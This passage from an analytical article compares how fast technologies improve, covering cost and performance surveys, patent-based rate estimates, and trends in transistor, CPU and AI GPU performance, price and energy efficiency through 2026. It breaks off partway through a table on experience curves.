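| Polyester fibre, the fastest of the other 48 | 12% | 5.8 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 |
| Median of all 53 | 7% | 10 |
| Onshore wind turbines (Denmark) | 4% | 17 |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 |

No technology has a rate between 12 and 36 percent. The mean is 11 percent, well above the median, because the five fast technologies contribute almost half the total. A forecaster who used the mean would therefore match almost none of the technologies, since it is too high for most of the 53 technologies and less than a third of the rate of the slowest of the five fast ones.

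The performance per dollar of chips, with a log rate of about 34 percent, is at the edge of the fast group. But two of the five technologies in that group, transistors and computer memory, are products of the chip industry. If we also exclude hard disks, because computers drove demand for them, only DNA sequencing and laser diodes remain as independent examples of technologies that became cheaper this quickly.

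### How fast does performance improve?

Christopher Magee's group at MIT compared performance rather than cost. It divided technology into domains, each a set of inventions that perform the same function using the same body of knowledge. Incandescent lamps and LEDs both produce light but are separate domains because they rely on different science. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) covered 28 domains, and the group later added permanent magnets and hybrid corn to make 30.

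For each domain, Magee and colleagues chose a measure that matters to buyers, such as watts per dollar for solar cells, and collected published values over time. They plotted the logarithm of performance against the year and took the slope of the best-fitting line as the log rate. They report good exponential fits in all 28 domains. When they replaced time with the number of patents in the domain, as a proxy for effort, the fit was as good in fewer than half the domains.

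The 30 log rates that Triulzi and Magee list range from 1.2 percent a year for hybrid corn yields, a doubling time of 58 years, to 65 percent for optical telecommunication, a doubling time of 13 months. The median is about 15 percent, so a typical domain doubles in just under five years. The doubling times have a gap here too, though a narrower one, between the 13 domains that double in less than three years and the 17 that take more than four.

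Most of the 13 technologies store, process or transmit information, or make the chips that do. The rest are LEDs, 3D printing, genome sequencing and two kinds of medical scanner. Scanners depend heavily on computers to turn signals into images, so better chips may explain some of their rapid improvement. But technologies that handle information don't always improve quickly. Electrical telecommunication doubled only every 4.8 years, on a record that runs from the telegraph in 1858 to 1983.

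The results depend heavily on what the group chose to measure. For aircraft, it multiplied the number of passengers by speed, a measure that doubled every 5.7 years in data from 1926 to 1975. An aircraft can improve on this measure just by getting bigger, which Lienhard would not have counted as progress. Fuel burn in new jets, by contrast, has taken 67 years to halve. The power per kilogram of combustion engines has doubled about every 12 years and the mileage of new American vehicles every 47 years, which supports Knittel's finding that engines improved much more than mileage did.

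The measured rate also depends on the years covered. In Triulzi and Magee's data, which end in 2004, the amount of genome sequencing a dollar buys doubled every 2.4 years. In Farmer and Lafond's later 13-year series, which includes the arrival of much cheaper sequencing machines, the cost of sequencing halved every ten months. For solar power, the two collections agree closely, at 9.5 and 10 percent.

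The good exponential fits are less impressive than they look. Ten of the 30 domains have fewer than ten data points, including 3D printing with five, so an exponential can fit them well by chance. The researchers also estimated rates only from record-breaking values, so a plateau adds no data points. It lowers the fitted rate only if progress later resumes and sets a new record after the long gap. Otherwise the series ends at the last record and the fitted rate stays high.

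### Can patents reveal a rate that nobody has measured?

MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that the thirty domains account for less than 15 percent of US patents, and that researchers have rarely if ever measured long-run performance in software or clinical medicine. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to fill this gap by sorting nearly all US patents into 1,757 domains and estimating an improvement rate for each from the patents alone.

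The method uses the network of citations from patents to earlier patents. A patent is central if many chains of citations between earlier and later patents pass through it. The idea is that a domain improves faster when it builds on central inventions. Benson and Magee had found that a simpler measure, the number of citations a domain's patents receive in their first three years, correlated at 0.76 with measured rates, which would account for a little over half the variation among domains. Triulzi and Magee then compared many such measures by repeatedly fitting each one to a random half of the 30 domains and testing it on the other half, and measures of centrality predicted the rates best.

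An estimate takes four steps:

1. Find the domain's patents. For milling machines, these are the patents that belong both to class 409 in the American system and to class B23C in the international one.
2. Calculate the centrality of the patents that they cite. Older patents have had more time to gather citations, so compare each result with 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the network and rank it among patents of the same year.
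3. Average the ranks to get a score X between 0 and 1.
4. Convert the score to a log rate k, using the relationship between the two in the 30 measured domains.

The conversion is exponential. The scores and estimates that Triulzi and Magee publish fit this curve to within about 3 percent:

k ≈ 0.008 · e^(6.2X)

Raising the score by 0.1 therefore multiplies the estimated rate by almost 1.9. Milling machines score 0.265, which gives a rate of 4.2 percent a year, close to the measured 3.4 percent. Wireless communication scores 0.644, which gives 42.5 percent, compared with a measured 50.4 percent. Electronic computation has the highest score of the 30, at 0.782. Its estimated rate is 102 percent, about three times the measured 33 percent.

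Across the 30 domains, the typical estimate is wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Nine estimates are wrong by more than a factor of two, and seven of those are too high. The researchers fitted the curve to these same domains, so estimates for other domains are probably worse. An error of a factor of 1.5 would turn a true doubling time of six years into four or nine.

Singh and colleagues find that more than 60 percent of domains improve by less than 12.5 percent a year, and 83 percent by less than 25 percent. If these are log rates, as they are for the 30 measured domains, performance in most domains takes more than five and a half years to double. A few domains with very high estimates raise the mean to 19 percent. The rates roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. A log-normal curve that matches the 60 and 83 percent figures has a median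 rate of 9 or 10 percent, or a doubling time of about seven years. On that curve, roughly one domain in ten doubles in two years or less.

The fast end of this distribution is less trustworthy than its overall shape. According to MIT News, estimates in the published version of the study range from 2 percent a year, for removing hair and wrinkles mechanically, to 216 percent, for a type of information-exchange system. On the curve above, 216 percent would require a score of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on whether it is an annual rate or a log rate, and none of the 30 measured domains scores that high. Magee told MIT News that the domains with estimates above the Moore's law rate are mostly software and algorithms. None of the measured domains is software, so these estimates could not be checked directly, and the estimate for the closest measured domain, electronic computation, is three times too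 high.

Patents also capture only part of what makes a technology better. Companies keep some inventions secret, and some discoveries do not qualify for a patent. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) recommends treating the estimates with caution and suggests measuring actual progress in a random sample of the domains. A random sample would provide a much better test than the original 30 domains, because those were ones for which someone had already found data.

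### How the choice of data affects the rates

| Survey | Technologies | Median doubling or halving time | Share at two years or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lienhard | 14 | 10 years | 3 of 14 |
| Farmer and Lafond (costs) | 53 | 10 years | 5 of 53 |
| Triulzi and Magee (performance) | 30 | 5 years | 8 of 30 |
| Singh and colleagues (inferred from patents) | 1,757 | about 7 years | about 1 in 10 |

The share of fast technologies varies threefold between sources, probably in large part because of how the researchers found their data. Farmer and Lafond write that they chose technologies mainly by whether data existed. Magee's group likewise looked for long series in reputable sources. People are more likely to publish decades of figures for a technology that is improving quickly, so both collections probably contain too many fast technologies. The eight fast technologies in the MIT data are therefore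 a poor guide to how common such rates are. The patent estimates cover nearly everything and suggest a share closer to one in ten, but they depend on a curve fitted to the same 30 domains.

The cost data have a different imbalance. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and many of those series stop around 1972 because they come from a Boston Consulting Group book published that year. They cover the postwar boom and end just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised raw material prices for plastics and many other chemicals. Longer series might well have shown slower declines. The median decline hardly depends on chemicals and metals, though, since it is 7 or 8 percent among the other 14 technologies.

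Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity. That made sense for a study of improving technologies, but it biases a base rate upward. Restoring the 13 lowers the median log rate to about 6 percent and lengthens the halving time from ten years to about twelve. Some of the 13 may have been improving. The cost of Brazilian ethanol fell about 5 percent a year, as fast as that of geothermal electricity, but it fluctuated too much for the decline to be clear.

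Unrecorded changes in quality bias the rates in the opposite direction. Television sets improved greatly as their prices fell, but prices per set don't reflect the improvement. Power stations became cleaner and safer, which raised the cost of a kilowatt-hour without being counted as a benefit. Correcting for quality would therefore raise the rates of some slow technologies, but it could hardly close the gap between them and the fast five. A product whose cost falls 7 percent a year would also need to double in quality every two and a half years to match laser diodes. Most of the slow technologies are chemicals, which need little correction because their quality changed little. Phenol, for example, was much the same product in 1970 as in 1960.

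## How fast have computers and AI chips improved?

Unlike the price of phenol, the price of a computer chip is almost useless as a measure of progress, because a processor sold in 2010 did so much more than one sold in 2000. Researchers therefore divide the price by something the chip provides, such as transistors, instructions per second or arithmetic operations per second, and the doubling time depends on which they choose. The amount a dollar buys has doubled about every two years for the arithmetic that AI uses most, but only about every nine years for the speed at which a chip can read its memory, which limits much of the same work.

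### Transistors and computers up to 2004

In a 1965 paper, Moore predicted that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. He thought manufacturers could fit that many on about a quarter of a square inch of silicon with the precision they already had. The economist Kenneth Flamm notes that Moore had not foreseen how quickly components would shrink. In *Measuring Moore’s Law*, Flamm (2021) also traces the popular 18-month version of the law to memory chips. From the mid-1970s, manufacturers released a new generation of memory chip every three years with four times the capacity of the last, so capacity doubled every 18 months.

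Moore's law on its own gives no cost. Flamm gets one by splitting the cost of a transistor into two factors:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

Until the mid-1990s, the industry introduced a new manufacturing process about every three years. Each one made the smallest features 30 percent narrower, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, the discs from which they cut chips. The cost of a transistor therefore halved every three years, falling 21 percent a year. When the industry began introducing new processes every two years, the cost fell 29 percent a year.

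Flamm treats this decline of 20 to 30 percent a year as a minimum, because it counts only the effect of shrinking. Engineers also packed circuits more tightly, and prices often fell much faster. The price of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, fell 46 percent a year from 1974 to 1980, halving every 14 months. Gains beyond shrinking probably also explain why transistors halve in cost every 1.4 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, when shrinking alone would take two or three years.

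Estimates for whole processors are similar. Epoch AI collected several in 2022. The oldest is by William Nordhaus, whose data on the cost of computation go back to calculation by hand. He found that the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys doubled every 1.6 years in the era of electronic computers. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) got 1.7 years for instructions and 2.3 years for floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. A series by AI Impacts that starts in 1940 also gives 2.3 years.

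### Dennard scaling and its end

For decades, shrinking transistors made them faster as well as cheaper, without increasing the power used per unit of chip area. This pattern is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. When a transistor becomes 30 percent shorter, it switches in 30 percent less time, so the chip's clock can run about 40 percent faster. Each transistor also uses half the power and takes up half the space, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many without using more electricity or giving off more heat.

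The rule stopped working around 2003 or 2004. Transistors kept shrinking, but running them at higher speeds took disproportionately more power, and manufacturers could not remove the heat without expensive cooling. Intel's fastest chips stayed at about 4 gigahertz for years.

Flamm measured the speed of Intel desktop processors using SPEC benchmarks, which are standard sets of test programs. From 1995 to 2000, speed rose 58 percent a year on programs that use whole numbers and 64 percent on programs that use floating-point arithmetic, doubling about every year and a half. The rates fell to 33 and 34 percent, respectively, from 2000 to 2004. From 2005 to 2012 they were 17 and 25 percent, with doubling times of 4.4 and 3.1 years, and the rates barely changed through 2016. The price of battery packs has fallen since 2010 about as fast as processor speed was growing on whole-number programs,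 at 17 percent a year.

Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Heat also remained a problem, and one group of researchers projected that by 2018 up to half of a chip might have to stay off at any moment to prevent overheating.

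The fall in transistor costs slowed too. Figures Intel gave its shareholders imply that its cost per transistor fell 89 percent between 2002 and 2014, or 17 percent a year. The area of a transistor shrank by 96 percent in that time, but the cost of processing each square millimetre rose two and a half times. Companies that pay others to make their chips complained that transistors had stopped getting cheaper with the process introduced around 2012. NVIDIA and AMD, the two main designers of graphics chips, skipped that process and waited five years for the next.

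Economists disagree about how much the decline in processor prices slowed. The US government's price index for microprocessors fell about 50 percent a year in the late 1990s and 3 percent a year from 2011 to 2015. Another study found that Intel's prices, adjusted for quality, kept falling as fast as before. Flamm attributes that result to chip features that the study's statistical model left out. His explanation is more likely, because the declines in the government index and in his own index of Intel's list prices both slowed, as did the growth in benchmark scores.

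### Graphics chips from 2006 to 2025

Amdahl's law does little to limit graphics processing units (GPUs) in AI work, because most of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which thousands of small processing units can do side by side. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For 26 models that AI researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13. The researchers suspected that laboratories had been moving to better GPUs over time, which would make progress look faster than it was. They settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and called two years too aggressive.

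Del Sozzo and colleagues find faster rates in a narrower set of chips, the 102 datacenter GPUs that NVIDIA released from 2007 to 2025. Performance per chip doubled every 1.43 years at 16-bit precision and every 1.67 years at 32-bit. Memory size doubled every 3.3 years, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, doubled every 3.4 years. Launch prices doubled every five years and rated power every 15 years.

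A large part of the 16-bit gain came from two additions to NVIDIA's chips. In 2016 NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, and in 2017 it added Tensor Cores, which multiply small tables of numbers in a single operation. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the two together raised 16-bit performance by roughly a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. Performance doubled every 1.43 years, or about 12.6 times over the 18 years. Without the two additions, it would have doubled roughly every 1.9 years.

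NVIDIA also gained AI speed by sacrificing speed at 64-bit precision, which scientific simulations often need. Its best chips have become slower at 64-bit work since the H100 of 2022, and by 2025 AMD's top chip was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at such work. As with cars and mileage, the measured rate of improvement depends on what the manufacturer chose to improve as well as what engineers made possible.

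All of these trends are slower when measured per dollar. 16-bit performance per dollar doubled every two years, which is the doubling time used so far. 32-bit performance per dollar grew 31 percent a year, doubling every 2.5 years. Memory size per dollar grew 9 percent a year, doubling every 8 years, and memory bandwidth per dollar grew 7.8 percent a year, doubling every 9.2 years.

These rates use current dollars. If general inflation averaged 2.5 percent a year, bandwidth per constant dollar doubled in about seven years, the same time that solar modules took to halve in cost in Farmer and Lafond's data. So a datacenter GPU belongs among the fastest-improving technologies if the measure is arithmetic, and among ordinary ones if the measure is bandwidth. (The price is for the whole chip, so the bandwidth figure describes what a GPU buyer gets for a dollar, which can differ from the price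 of memory bought separately.)

Memory bandwidth matters because a chip cannot calculate with numbers it has not yet read. When a language model writes text for one user, the chip reads nearly all of the model's active parameters from memory for each new word or part of a word, and uses each parameter for only about two operations. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) compares chips against a line at about 300 operations per byte, which means a chip on that line would have to do about 300 operations with every byte it reads to stay fully busy. Operators get closer to that number by serving many users at once, because the chip can then use each parameter it reads for all of them.

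Processing speed has steadily outgrown memory bandwidth. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, 16-bit operations per unit of bandwidth rose 32.5 percent a year, doubling every two and a half years. Making up the difference by reading more data would use a lot of energy, because reading a byte from a separate memory chip takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading one stored on the processor.

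### What buyers have got since 2023

Fitting a line through chip models gives a chip that sold a few thousand units the same weight as one that sold millions. Epoch AI avoids this in its 2026 estimate by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the money buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units) / Σ(price × units)

The sums cover 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and two Chinese designers. The 1.7-year doubling time given earlier comes from this calculation.

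Growth was uneven because buyers stayed with one product line and then switched quickly, according to the sales data. Until mid-2024, most spending went to NVIDIA's H100 and H200, so performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year. Buyers then moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation within a few quarters, and the chips they bought in 2025 provided 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

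Twelve quarters therefore cover little more than one change of chip generation. Epoch AI calculated its confidence interval by resampling those quarters, but neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

A comparison over a longer period gives the same rate. NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and performs about 200 times as much computation. It therefore provides 37 times as much computation per dollar, which implies a doubling time of 1.7 years over those nine years. But both results depend on how Epoch AI compares chips that use different number formats.

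### Number formats and Huang's law

A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Fewer bits make the number less precise, but the circuits that handle it are smaller and the chip has less data to move. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the operations a chip can perform each second. Part of the growth in operations per second has therefore come from using less precise numbers.

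Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, relies heavily on this effect. In an early version, GPU performance rose 25-fold every five years, doubling every 1.1 years. In 2024 NVIDIA presented a thousandfold gain over eight years, a doubling time of 0.8 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace the later version to two chips. The P100 of 2016 performs 19 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while the B200 of 2024 performs 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The B200 reaches that speed only with sparsity, a feature that doubles the rated speed by skipping calculations when at least two of every four numbers are zero.

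A thousandfold gain is ten doublings. Two came from lowering precision from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and one came from sparsity. The other seven, over eight years, give a doubling time of 1.1 years. That is still faster than the long-run trend of 1.43 years, because the comparison starts just before NVIDIA added Tensor Cores.

Buyers gain from lower precision if their models work as well with it. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) notes favourable results from training models in 8-bit and even 4-bit formats. But these gains can't continue for long, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* concludes that designers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025 and have little or no room left. Extending Huang's law therefore means extending a trend in which three of the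 last ten doublings are close to unrepeatable.

The same effect is easy to miss in more careful comparisons. Epoch AI writes that NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, cost six times as much as the P100 but performs 17 times as much computation per dollar. At 16-bit precision, the H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, 52 times as many as the P100, so the gain per dollar is only about ninefold. The 17-fold figure appears to use the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. Over the six years between the two chips, a 17-fold gain implies doubling every 1.5 years, while a ninefold gain implies doubling every 1.9 years.

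In its spending-weighted estimate, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, which is meant to ensure that doing twice as many operations at half the precision does not count as a gain. This works if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. But NVIDIA's B300 does 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, a ratio of 3.1. Its score is therefore 56,000 at 4 bits and 36,000 at 8 bits. The P100, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores 304, so the 200-fold gain that Epoch AI reports fits only the B300's 4-bit score.

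This matters because the GB300, which combines B300 chips with an NVIDIA processor, accounted for more than half of all spending at the end of 2025. If we rate it by its 8-bit speed and refit Epoch AI's quarterly figures, the growth rate falls from 49 percent a year to about 40, and the doubling time rises from 1.7 years to about two. The right rate depends on how many buyers can use 4-bit arithmetic. The two-year figure is better for those who can't, and is close to what Del Sozzo and colleagues find over a much longer period.

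### Other reasons the estimates differ

The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on which chips are included. Earlier work by Epoch AI on about 170 devices from several manufacturers found that 16-bit performance rose 36 percent a year, compared with 62 percent in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data. Performance per dollar rose 30 percent a year in Epoch AI's data and 41 percent in Del Sozzo and colleagues'. Epoch AI gave rarely used devices as much weight as common ones, and it fitted separate trends to performance with and without Tensor Cores, which removed the jump in performance that Tensor Cores brought. An analysis by Baily and colleagues also included laptop and gaming GPUs, ignored Tensor Cores, and found that the cost of computation fell 24 percent a year, halving in 2.5 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues' selection best matches what AI companies buy, but a trend that excludes the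 jump may be better for forecasting years without a comparable invention.

The performance of each year's best chips grew faster than that of the whole range, by 69 percent a year at 16-bit precision, but their prices also rose faster, by 23 percent a year. As a result, their performance per dollar grew slightly more slowly than that of the whole range.

Prices are the weakest part of the data. NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for its datacenter chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar trends. Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid, and for most chips it uses one price throughout. Google and Amazon are the main users of the chips they design, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. That gives Google's TPU v6e 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100,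 compared with 2.3 times for NVIDIA's GB300, but the TPU figure leaves out the kind of profit margin that NVIDIA's customers pay.

That margin is large. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the components of AI chips was about $52 billion in 2025, while its sales data show that buyers spent about $196 billion on the chips. The two totals don't cover exactly the same companies, but components evidently account for only about a quarter of the price. NVIDIA could therefore greatly change performance per dollar by changing its margin, without any change in technology.

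All the rates so far also use peak speed, the figure on a chip's specification sheet. Chips reach it only at a clock speed that they cannot sustain for long, and only when data arrives fast enough. The fraction of peak speed that real workloads reach changes over time, so growth in peak speed can differ from growth in the work chips can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the amount of work the world's AI chips can do when running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Their peak computing power grew 2.6-fold, so they could do about 1.8 times as much of this work per unit of peak speed as a year before.

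Gains on particular workloads can be much larger. NVIDIA reports that, for the same electricity, a rack of 72 GB300 chips generates up to 15 times as much output as a server with eight H200s when running one large model, and up to 80 times as much with another. It also reports costs per unit of output up to ten times lower. These figures are best cases from the company that sells the chips. Memory may explain part of the difference between the two models. The second has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* lists 141 gigabytes of memory for an H200, so eight of them hold 1.1 terabytes, which is too little to fit the model.

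Peak speed per dollar can understate progress for a buyer who runs very large models. The gains it misses depend on the model, the software and the links between chips, and nobody has measured them over a decade. Peak speed is the only measure with a long enough record to compare with other industries.

### Energy efficiency

Energy use per operation has fallen about as fast as cost. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) divides the rated power of NVIDIA's datacenter chips by their speed and finds that the energy per 16-bit operation falls 31 percent a year, halving every 1.9 years. At each chip's lowest precision, energy per operation falls 42 percent a year, halving every 1.3 years. About a third of this faster decline, measured in log rates, comes from lower precision.

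The energy efficiency of 16-bit operations has improved much more slowly since 2020. The energy for a trillion operations fell from 14.1 joules on the P100 in 2016 to 1.28 on the A100 in 2020, halving about every 14 months. Tensor Cores were introduced during this period. By 2024 the B200 used 0.44 joules, a halving time of 2.6 years. Epoch AI says in its overview that leading chips become about 40 percent more efficient each year and double in efficiency about every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40 percent a year would double efficiency in 2.1 years. The 2.7-year figure is closer to the rate since 2020.

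### Prices in 2026

Every per-dollar trend above ends in 2025 or earlier, before a severe memory shortage. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year before, while shipments rose only about 4 percent. These figures imply that the average price rose about 4.5-fold, though part of that reflects a shift toward more expensive types. *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026) describes a similar rise at a Hong Kong shop, which used to sell 16 gigabytes of memory for HK$300 to HK$400 and now charges HK$1,500. Samsung's chief financial officer expects the shortage to deepen in 2027 and supply to stay tight through 2028.

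Memory was once among the fastest-improving products in the world, but its price declines have slowed sharply before. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reports Flamm's view that the steep price falls of the late 1990s, which he then put at 60 percent a year, could not last. He expected the rate to return to about 40 percent. In his later study, Korean price indexes for DRAM fell roughly 30 to 40 percent a year until 2011, then hardly moved through 2016. At the rate of improvement in Farmer and Lafond's data, a 4.5-fold price rise undoes more than three years of progress.

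These prices affect AI chips because the chips carry high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM placed next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that this memory's share of the chips' component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. If components make up about a quarter of a chip's price, memory makes up about a sixth. Doubling memory prices would then raise the chip's price by about 17 percent, if sellers passed on exactly the extra cost.

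Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, relays a Korea Economic Daily report that the price of a 36-gigabyte stack of HBM4, the newest kind of memory for AI chips, could rise from $600 to $1,300 in 2027. A chip with 288 gigabytes needs eight stacks, so its memory would cost $5,600 more.

Server prices have already gone up. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* linked the planned increase to memory costs. In November, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) described manufacturers raising prices months after customers had signed contracts. When performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, a 15 percent price rise cancels about four months of progress and a 45 percent rise about eleven. Servers also contain other parts, including large amounts of ordinary memory, so the prices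 of the AI chips themselves may have risen less. Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 because later sales estimates are incomplete, and it is too early to tell whether new chips have improved enough to offset the higher prices.

### The rates side by side

| Measure | Period | Annual change | Years to double (or halve, for costs and energy) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI chips** | | | | |
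| Cost of a transistor, from shrinking alone | to mid-1990s | −21% | 3.0 | Flamm |
| The same, with a new process every two years | from mid-1990s | −29% | 2.0 | Flamm |
| Intel's cost per transistor | 2002–2014 | −17% | 3.8 | Flamm |
| Desktop processor speed, whole-number programs | 1995–2000 | 58% | 1.5 | Flamm |
| The same | 2005–2012 | 17% | 4.4 | Flamm |
| **Performance of one NVIDIA datacenter chip** | | | | |
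| 16-bit operations per second | 2007–2025 | 62% | 1.4 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 32-bit operations per second | 2007–2025 | 51% | 1.7 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory size | 2007–2025 | 23% | 3.3 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth | 2007–2025 | 23% | 3.4 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Huang's law, mixing 16-bit and 4-bit speeds | 2016–2024 | 138% | 0.8 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
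| **Price and energy** | | | | |
| Launch price of one chip | 2007–2025 | 15% | 5.0 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Energy per 16-bit operation | 2016–2024 | −31% | 1.9 | *To Store or To Regenerate?* |
| **Performance per dollar** | | | | |
| 32-bit, 470 GPU models | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 | Epoch AI |
| 16-bit, NVIDIA datacenter chips | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 32-bit, NVIDIA datacenter chips | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
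| Memory size, NVIDIA datacenter chips | 2007–2025 | 9% | 8.0 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth, NVIDIA datacenter chips | 2007–2025 | 8% | 9.2 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| AI chips weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 | Epoch AI |
| The same, with the GB300 rated at 8 bits | 2023–2025 | about 40% | about 2 | Recalculated from Epoch AI |

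## Why have chips improved faster than engines and power plants?

Four things could explain the gap. Transistors can shrink, chip output has grown unusually fast, the industry has employed more and more researchers, and chips may be easier to improve one part at a time. Shrinking probably matters most, because engines and power plants have nothing like it, but sustaining it required a growing market and a great deal of research.

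### Shrinking

A bit stored in a small transistor is as useful as a bit stored in a large one, so engineers can halve a transistor's length and width and fit four in the space of one. This doesn't work for a car, because a car half as long and half as wide cannot carry the same family. An airliner still has to lift its passengers and push them through the air, however good its engines are.

Because area depends on the square of width, density grows twice as fast as width shrinks, measured in log rates. When the industry cut widths by 30 percent every three years, they shrank at a log rate of 12 percent a year. Polyester fibre, the fastest-improving of the 48 ordinary technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, got cheaper at the same rate. But chip density grew at 24 percent a year, and at 36 percent once the industry introduced a new process every two years.

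While Dennard scaling lasted, each new process fit twice as many transistors into the same area and let them switch about 1.4 times as fast. The same area could therefore do almost three times as much work, so computing power grew with the cube of the shrinkage. Chip engineers improved their precision about as quickly as the best ordinary industries cut their costs, but geometry made chips improve at two or three times that rate.

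Transistors also started much further from their physical limits. A power plant that turns 60 percent of its heat into electricity has less than one doubling of efficiency left. In computing, Landauer's limit says that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. NVIDIA's B200 uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, roughly 150 million times as much. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, that leaves room for about 17 doublings in efficiency. This limit has not slowed silicon transistors for most of their history, though they may stop improving long before they reach it.

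Geometry explains why better precision brings such large gains, but not why precision kept improving or why the improvement stayed affordable. Shrinking transistors makes them cheaper only if the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon rises more slowly than transistor density. Flamm cites an estimate that this cost rose 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998. According to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026), moving to larger wafers reduces the cost of each chip by about 30 percent. The last such move came around 2002. Manufacturers expected the next one in time for the process that Intel adopted in 2012, but it had not happened by 2020.

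Chipmakers buy much of their precision from other companies. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai attributes progress in microprocessors to the repeated adoption of better equipment from upstream suppliers. A new manufacturing process needs better optics, materials and design software at the same time, so the industry drew up a shared roadmap to coordinate them. Flamm credits this roadmap with helping new processes arrive faster in the mid-1990s. He also describes a feedback loop in which cheaper computers reduced the cost of modelling and designing the next chips. AI may now strengthen this loop. Better engines do much less to help engineers design the next ones.

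### Growing output

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that aircraft got cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. Wright's law is the hypothesis that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = a · y^(−α)

Here y is the number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first unit, and α measures how quickly cost falls as y grows. Each doubling of y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), so cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), called the learning rate. Early studies of aircraft found a learning rate of about 20 percent, which corresponds to an α of 0.32. At that rate, the 200th aircraft costs 80 percent as much as the 100th.

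Time does not appear in this formula, yet over a few decades Wright's law and the generalized Moore's law usually give similar predictions. Scientific American credits the explanation to the political scientist Devendra Sahal, who published it in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a steady log rate r, then y = y₀ · e^(rt), and substituting this into Wright's law gives

cost = (a · y₀^(−α)) · e^(−αrt)

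The term in brackets is a constant, so cost falls exponentially with time, at a log rate of α times r. An industry with a learning rate of 20 percent would cut its costs by 1.6 percent a year if its cumulative production grew 5 percent a year. If production grew 60 percent a year, costs would fall 19 percent a year at the same learning rate.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated these quantities for 51 technologies, nearly all of those in Farmer and Lafond's study. The first two columns of figures are log rates. Some differ slightly from the rates given earlier because the two studies cover different years.

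| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in cumulative production | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 59% | 61% | 47% |
| Transistors | 50% | 58% | 44% |
| DRAM | 45% | 63% | 38% |
| Laser diodes | 29% | 82% | 17% |
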